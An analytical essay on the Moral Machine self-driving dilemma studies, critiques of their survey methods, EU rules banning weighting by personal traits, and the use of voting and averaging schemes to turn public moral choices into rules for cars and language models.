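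In their published reply, Awad and colleagues object to the wording. They point out that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would presumably choose it under that description. They note that on half the questions, support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. But the two studies also used different kinds of samples, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

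Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on some other attribute. If millions had done so, the effect for age would have been small. But Bigman and Gray's first study suggests that people don't behave this way. Chance alone decided who got the third option, so about 98% of those forced to choose between men and women would presumably have preferred equal treatment. Had they all flipped a coin, women would have won at most 51% of the choices, not 87.7%. It seems that many people lean towards saving women if someone has to die, yet do not want a car to follow that rule. (Moral Machine visitors did have other attributes to fall back on, so the lean might be weaker there.)

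The best evidence in the reply comes from sliders that visitors could use after a session to set how much each attribute should count, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most age settings favored the young. The preference for high-status people disappeared, as the most common setting for status was the midpoint.

| Attribute | Forced choices in the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | With an equal-treatment option (Bigman and Gray) |
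|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favoured more | Save more | Saving more was the most common answer |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Save the young | About 80% chose equality |
| Obeying the signal | Moderately favoured the lawful | Save the lawful | Equality led in the first study; 53.1% spared the lawful in the second |
| Status | Favoured higher status | Equality | 84.7% chose equality (second study) |
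| Fitness | Favoured the fit | Equality | 88.8% chose equality (second study) |
| Sex | Favoured women | Equality | 97.9%, then 92.6%, chose equality |

The exchange nearly settles the question for sex, fitness and status. People show a preference when forced to choose, but when the two sides asked more directly, both found little demand for programming that preference into cars. Both also found support for saving more people.

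The question of age remains open. The site set each slider's starting position using the person's own forced choices, which may have kept answers close to those choices. Results were similar among people who moved the age slider, but its starting position could still have influenced them. Bigman and Gray's question could instead hide a mild preference for children, because someone who would express that preference on a slider might choose "equally" when given only three options. A sensible next test would randomly assign people to several wordings, including the harsh one about indiscriminate killing.

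### Volunteers, certain deaths and rare crashes

About 70% of respondents were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The large sample does not correct this skew. It makes the standard error of the age effect tiny (0.0008), but the standard error measures only random error.

Awad and colleagues reweighted the American data to match the population's age, sex, income and education. The five strongest effects kept their order and changed little, and only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This suggests that the sample's demographic imbalance did not distort most of the American results. Reweighting does not correct for any other differences between people who enjoy such a website and those who don't, and the researchers did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

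"The Moral Machine experiment" also suggests that its respondents resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That would be a good defence of the sample in a study of what buyers want, but pedestrians also bear the risk, and they don't choose which rules the cars on their street follow.

The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty, since the car always correctly identifies who is a child or an executive, and someone always dies. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. This certainty could easily affect the answers. A person might favour a child over an elderly man and still object to a car that swerves towards the man because its camera data give a 70% chance that the other figure is a child.

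Another common objection is that such crashes hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that their frequency is hard to estimate, partly because drivers who die can't report whether they faced a dilemma, and that society needs to agree on a rule however rare the crashes are. This is a fair argument for having some rule but a weaker one for having a detailed rule, because "brake hard and ignore who people are" is also a rule and is much easier to build and check.

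The most serious objection is that cars mostly distribute risk rather than pick victims. A car that passes a cyclist chooses how much room to leave, and more room for the cyclist may mean a slightly higher chance of hitting an oncoming vehicle. Awad and colleagues describe this as the more common problem, but their experiment doesn't measure it. The data don't show whether someone who would sacrifice an older person to save a child would also accept doubling an older person's risk from one in a million to two in a million. A choice experiment could measure this directly by making each group's risk an attribute. Its results would be more useful to engineers, but people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and the Moral Machine site would probably have attracted fewer visitors with such questions.

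### The German rules and later law

Awad and colleagues compared the public's choices with the rules for automated driving that a German government ethics commission published in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life before animal life, as respondents did. Respondents also strongly supported sacrificing a few people to save many, which Rule 9 neither requires nor rules out. But Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age.

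Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who choose not to favour children would have to explain why, and would face a "strong backlash" when a car sacrificed a child. They do not argue that governments must follow the survey on age. The experiment did not test the predicted backlash, because it measured people's choices before a crash, not their reactions after one. People might be just as angry at a company whose car had hit a pensioner by design.

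European Union lawmakers have since sided with the commission on personal features. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding requirements for approving fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as trips on predefined routes. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". It also may not put the lives of people inside the car ahead of the lives of people outside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, mainly for automated parking, but left both provisions unchanged.

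The ban conflicts with the Moral Machine's result on age but fits the majority view in Bigman and Gray's surveys. Manufacturers can comply fairly easily, since a car that never estimates age or status cannot weigh them. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also take road users' vulnerability into account when avoiding or softening a collision. A car may therefore presumably leave more room for a child on a bicycle, as long as it doesn't give the child's life more weight when a death is unavoidable.

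The provisions on unavoidable risk contain no rule about the number of lives at stake, although the evidence on public preferences is strongest on that point. Germany's own law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, has a similar weakness, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). It requires an accident-avoidance system but regulates moral dilemmas only in part. Kirchmair argues that the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to give a prominent role to minimising harm, possibly even where that means weighing some lives against others.

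### Scoring language models against the human average

The results have also become a benchmark for AI, and other researchers have used the data to build a voting system for such dilemmas. In Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, 75 versions of language models answered 5,000 or 10,000 generated dilemmas each. Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured their distance from the human ones:

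D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's effect for an attribute and h is the human effect. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was typically about 21% closer to the human average, although size explained only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially among smaller models.

Takemoto presents this as evidence that moral judgement improves with scale, while noting that the human average is no universal moral standard and comes mostly from Western respondents. These caveats undermine the claim. Suppose two models matched the human average on everything except age. A model that ignored age, following the European rule, would be 0.49 from the average. A model that spared the younger group 99% of the time would be equally far away, at 0.98 − 0.49 = 0.49, so both would get the same score.

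A model also scores better if it favours executives over homeless people, a preference that Moral Machine users dropped when they set the sliders. The larger models may also have learned more about the published results. Takemoto argues that models could not have memorised so many newly generated dilemmas, but a model trained on text reporting that people favour humans, larger groups and the young would not need to memorise them. A small distance shows that a model can reproduce the average forced choice of these volunteers. If alignment means acting as people would want a machine to act, the sliders and Bigman and Gray's surveys are a better guide on sex, fitness and status, and a model that followed them would score worse.

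## Turning many people's choices into a rule for AI

A choice experiment produces averages, and an average can favor a feature that most respondents oppose. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this can happen with the average marginal component effect (AMCE) even when every respondent chooses rationally.

### What the average hides

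Suppose five people compare proposals for AI rules. Each proposal prioritises either safety or innovation, and leaves oversight to either government or firms. Three people care most about safety and break ties in favour of government oversight. The other two care most about having firms do the oversight and break ties in favour of safety. The table shows how each group ranks the four possible proposals, and how often a proposal would beat a rival drawn at random from the same four (an identical rival counts as half a win).

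| Proposal | Three safety-first people | Two oversight-first people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, government | 1st (87.5%) | 3rd (37.5%) |
| Safety, firms | 2nd (62.5%) | 1st (87.5%) |
| Innovation, government | 3rd (37.5%) | 4th (12.5%) |
| Innovation, firms | 4th (12.5%) | 2nd (62.5%) |

For each of the three, switching from firms to government raises a proposal's chances by 0.25. For each of the two, it lowers them by 0.50. The average is

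AMCE = [3 × 0.25 + 2 × (−0.50)] / 5 = −0.05

Government oversight makes a proposal less likely to be chosen, even though three out of five people prefer it. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) reflects the strength of people's preferences as well as their direction. The two people who would give up safety to keep government out therefore outweigh the three who mildly prefer oversight.

Defenders of the AMCE accept this arithmetic but say that the AMCE measures something else, which is how a feature changes a proposal's expected vote share. If people voted on the proposals, government oversight would lower a proposal's expected share by 5 points, as the AMCE correctly predicts. Defenders add that counting how many people prefer a feature can mislead too. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but hardly any would change their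 vote over it.

The three safety-first people form a majority and agree on everything, so their preference wins every vote.

| Question | Quantity | Answer for government oversight |
|---|---|---|
| How does it change a proposal's average support? | AMCE | Down 5 points |
| How does it change the chance of winning a majority vote? | Probability of winning | Up 25 points |
| How many people prefer it, all else equal? | Share of people | 60% |

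Random assignment is enough to estimate the AMCE, but estimating the probability of winning also requires a statistical model. A typical conjoint survey can't estimate the share of people who prefer a feature, because each person completes too few tasks, so a researcher who wants that share should ask people directly. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found an overall effect of about 3 points in favour of government rules, which is too small to establish whether most people prefer them.

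### A voting rule for cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from the Moral Machine to build a rule that a car could follow. Philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, so they proposed that machines use society's opinions as an approximation. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect choices. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each, which is fewer than the "few dozen" they suggest.
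2. Learn a model of each voter. The model gives every feature of an outcome a weight, such as the number of victims or their ages, and adds up the weights to score the outcome.
3. Summarise the models in a single one. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, describe this as simply averaging everyone's weights.
4. Vote. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts what share of voters would rank the options in each possible order, and a voting rule picks the winner.

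The vote applies only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

The voter model resembles the logit model but uses a normally distributed random term:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal scores give a probability of one half.

Noothigattu and his co-authors prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here, even though different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The option with the highest score in the summary model always wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This is because, if A scores higher than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no such rule could elect B and reject A. The car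 can therefore pick the highest-scoring option without holding an election.

The guarantee applies to the voters the summary model predicts, who may differ from the real voters. Suppose the three safety-first people give safety a weight of 2 and government a weight of 1, and the other two give safety 1 and government −2. These weights reproduce the rankings in the table. The average weights are 1.6 for safety and −0.2 for government, so "safety, firms" scores 1.6 and "safety, government" scores 1.4. The averaged rule picks firms, but the five people would vote three to two for government.

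### Minorities and strategic answers

Averaging helped the minority in that example, but Feffer and colleagues show that it can also leave a minority with less than its fair share. They assume two groups, each with identical members, and dilemmas that are equally likely to pull in any direction. If one draws each group's weights as an arrow, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

share won = angle between the average and the majority / angle between the two groups

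A minority of 40% wins 37% of disputes when its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, and 26% when the angle is 150 degrees, so that the groups nearly oppose each other. A minority of 20% wins 16% of disputes at right angles and 6% at 150 degrees.

The two people who wanted firms to handle oversight did better because there were only four proposals, and two of the three disputed pairs differed only in oversight, the attribute they cared about most. So whether averaging is fair to a minority depends on which dilemmas arise, and no one can predict that from a survey of opinions.

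Dishonest answers make matters worse. Suppose the five people report their weights directly, and everyone must spread the same total strength across the two attributes. The majority could report weights of about 0.8 for safety and 2.1 for government instead of their true weights of 2 and 1. The averages would then be about 0.9 and 0.45, which is exactly the two-to-one ratio the majority wants. The minority could not counter this, because its best response is still to tell the truth. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such a contest has a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. There is no stable outcome if the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

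This is a weak objection to the existing data, because Moral Machine visitors clicked on pictures and had little reason to think that cars would follow their choices. It would become serious if a government announced that it would base the rules on its next survey. Anyone who knew roughly what the average answer would be could then gain by exaggerating, without conspiring with others.

Other ways to combine the answers also have problems. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but if people split into two groups whose members all agree, the larger group always gets its way. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives each group a chance of deciding that matches its size, but few people would want a random stranger to decide whom cars should save.

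In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) instead ask which options society should consent to. They give three grounds for refusing an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Any number of options can pass, including none.

Their preferred rule gives a group of s people out of n the power to block this share of the options:

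blocking power = s / (n − s)

Twenty people out of 100 could block up to a quarter of the options (20/80), provided they all disapprove of those options and rank them at the bottom. Half the voters acting together could block every option, so an option needs the approval of at least half to pass.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 60 sets of 100 driving policies and 60 sets of 100 kidney patients. The driving tests used 137 voters whose weights came from Moral Machine data, and the kidney tests used 301 survey respondents. In 37 of the kidney sets and none of the driving sets, a rule that accepted anything with majority approval let through options that a minority was entitled to block.

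The result for cars is less reassuring than it looks because Moral Machine visitors never said which policies they would accept. The researchers had to generate approvals, for example by assuming that each voter approves of a certain top share of the policies. The rule also gives power to whoever writes the list of policies. Adding terrible options can lift a bad one out of a minority's bottom quarter, so the minority can no longer block it.

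### People who change their minds

All these methods assume that each person has preferences to count. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, checked how stable such preferences are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. An earlier study by Boerstler and others (2024) examined the same problem with fewer than 50 participants.

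If the changes were random, averaging over a million people would mostly cancel them out. But some people changed in a consistent direction, relying more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case a designer should follow it. It isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone.

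The voter model also gives smaller weights to people who answer erratically, so they have less influence on the average unless someone rescales the weights. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability differs between demographic groups, so a voting rule built this way could unintentionally give some groups less say.

### Reasons that a simple model misses

A model that adds up weights also assumes that people reason by adding. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and found that ten used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a linear model. Someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it is heavy, while a linear model would penalise every drink equally. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

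Noothigattu and his co-authors could reply that they chose a linear model only for illustration and that their framework allows more complex ones. That answers the point about thresholds, although complex models need more than 14 answers per person. It doesn't help with the people who were unsure, because a forced choice records hesitant and confident answers the same way.

Language models can represent more complicated reasoning, but they may hide disagreement. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kidney dilemmas that people had also answered. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for each of the eight models scored on this measure. The models also rarely chose the coin-flip option. Training them on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer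 to people's and made them express more indecision, though still not in the way people do.

Consistency is arguably good in a rule, since similar patients should get similar treatment. It is more of a problem if a doctor asks a model for advice and gets a firm answer to a question that divides the public.

### When context changes the weights

Survey dilemmas also leave out circumstances that might change how much a moral consideration should count. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. In their example, the public gives utilitarianism (judging actions by their consequences) a weight of 0.6 and duty-based ethics a weight of 0.4. But the robot has little time to predict what will happen to the insulin, so when scoring the insulin option, Szabo and Modgil reduce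 utilitarianism's weight to 0.2 and raise that of duty-based ethics to 0.8.

This can break a rule that seems beyond dispute, the *weak Pareto principle*: if every theory ranks one action above another, so should the overall ranking. Suppose utilitarianism gives the insulin 10 points and the patient 8, while duty-based ethics gives them 2 and 1. (These scores are invented; the weights are Szabo and Modgil's.) Both theories favour the insulin, yet the totals favour the patient:

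insulin: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

patient: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2

Here, the ethical theories all agree, and the method weights them by their popular support. The result does not show that a rule would override a choice on which every individual agreed. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a flaw.

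It does look like a flaw in this example. Doubt about the insulin is a reason to trust its utilitarian score less, but the method shifts weight to a theory that happens to use smaller numbers. The problem disappears if context changes a theory's weight equally for all the actions in a choice, because when every theory scores one action higher than another, an average that uses the same weights for both actions does too. Designers can therefore account for context and keep the Pareto principle, but they could no longer trust a theory more about one action than about another.

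### From what people choose to what AI should do

Even with a perfect method of counting, "most people choose X" is only a fact about people. To conclude that an AI system should do X, one also needs the premise that AI systems should do what most people choose on questions of this kind.

One argument for that premise is that self-driving cars and hospital software affect people who never agreed to their rules, and engineers have no special authority to settle moral disputes for everyone else. Dong and colleagues assume that society's consent is legitimate only to the extent that it represents and respects the input of those affected. A practical argument is that people may refuse to use or share the road with machines whose rules they find repugnant. Conitzer and others also suggest, in a position paper quoted by Noothigattu and his co-authors, that individual moral mistakes may cancel out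 when many people's judgments are combined.

Averaging many people's choices cancels their errors only if those errors differ, so a prejudice that many of them share remains in the average. Respondents in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and a car that followed their average preference would do the same.

Rights are another obstacle, because they exist partly to protect people from majorities. The kidney surveys described patients' past violent crimes, and most respondents might well put former offenders last, but that alone would not justify a hospital in doing the same.

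The answers may also be poorly informed. Some interviewees in the kidney study said that more information about the patients might change their decisions, and a few changed their minds within an hour or so of conversation. Having AI systems follow people's first answers is harder to defend than having them follow considered views.

One response is to screen preferences before counting them. The voting system for cars already screens some by putting the law ahead of the vote, so in the European Union it could not weigh age or status. Designers could also delete an attribute from the model. Respondents can do the screening themselves, as most did when Bigman and Gray let them choose to treat people equally. Someone still has to decide what to screen out, and another survey can't settle that without raising the same question. Legislatures and courts are better placed to decide, because they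 have to give reasons and people can challenge their decisions.

Another response is deliberation. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining votes with discussion, and Szabo and Modgil propose structured dialogues that would record people's reasons as well as their choices. Discussion is slow and involves far fewer people than a website, and confident speakers may sway the rest. A useful experiment would give people the same choice tasks before and after a discussion, and again a month later. If their answers changed and stayed changed, and they could explain why, the case for building the later answers into a machine would be much stronger.
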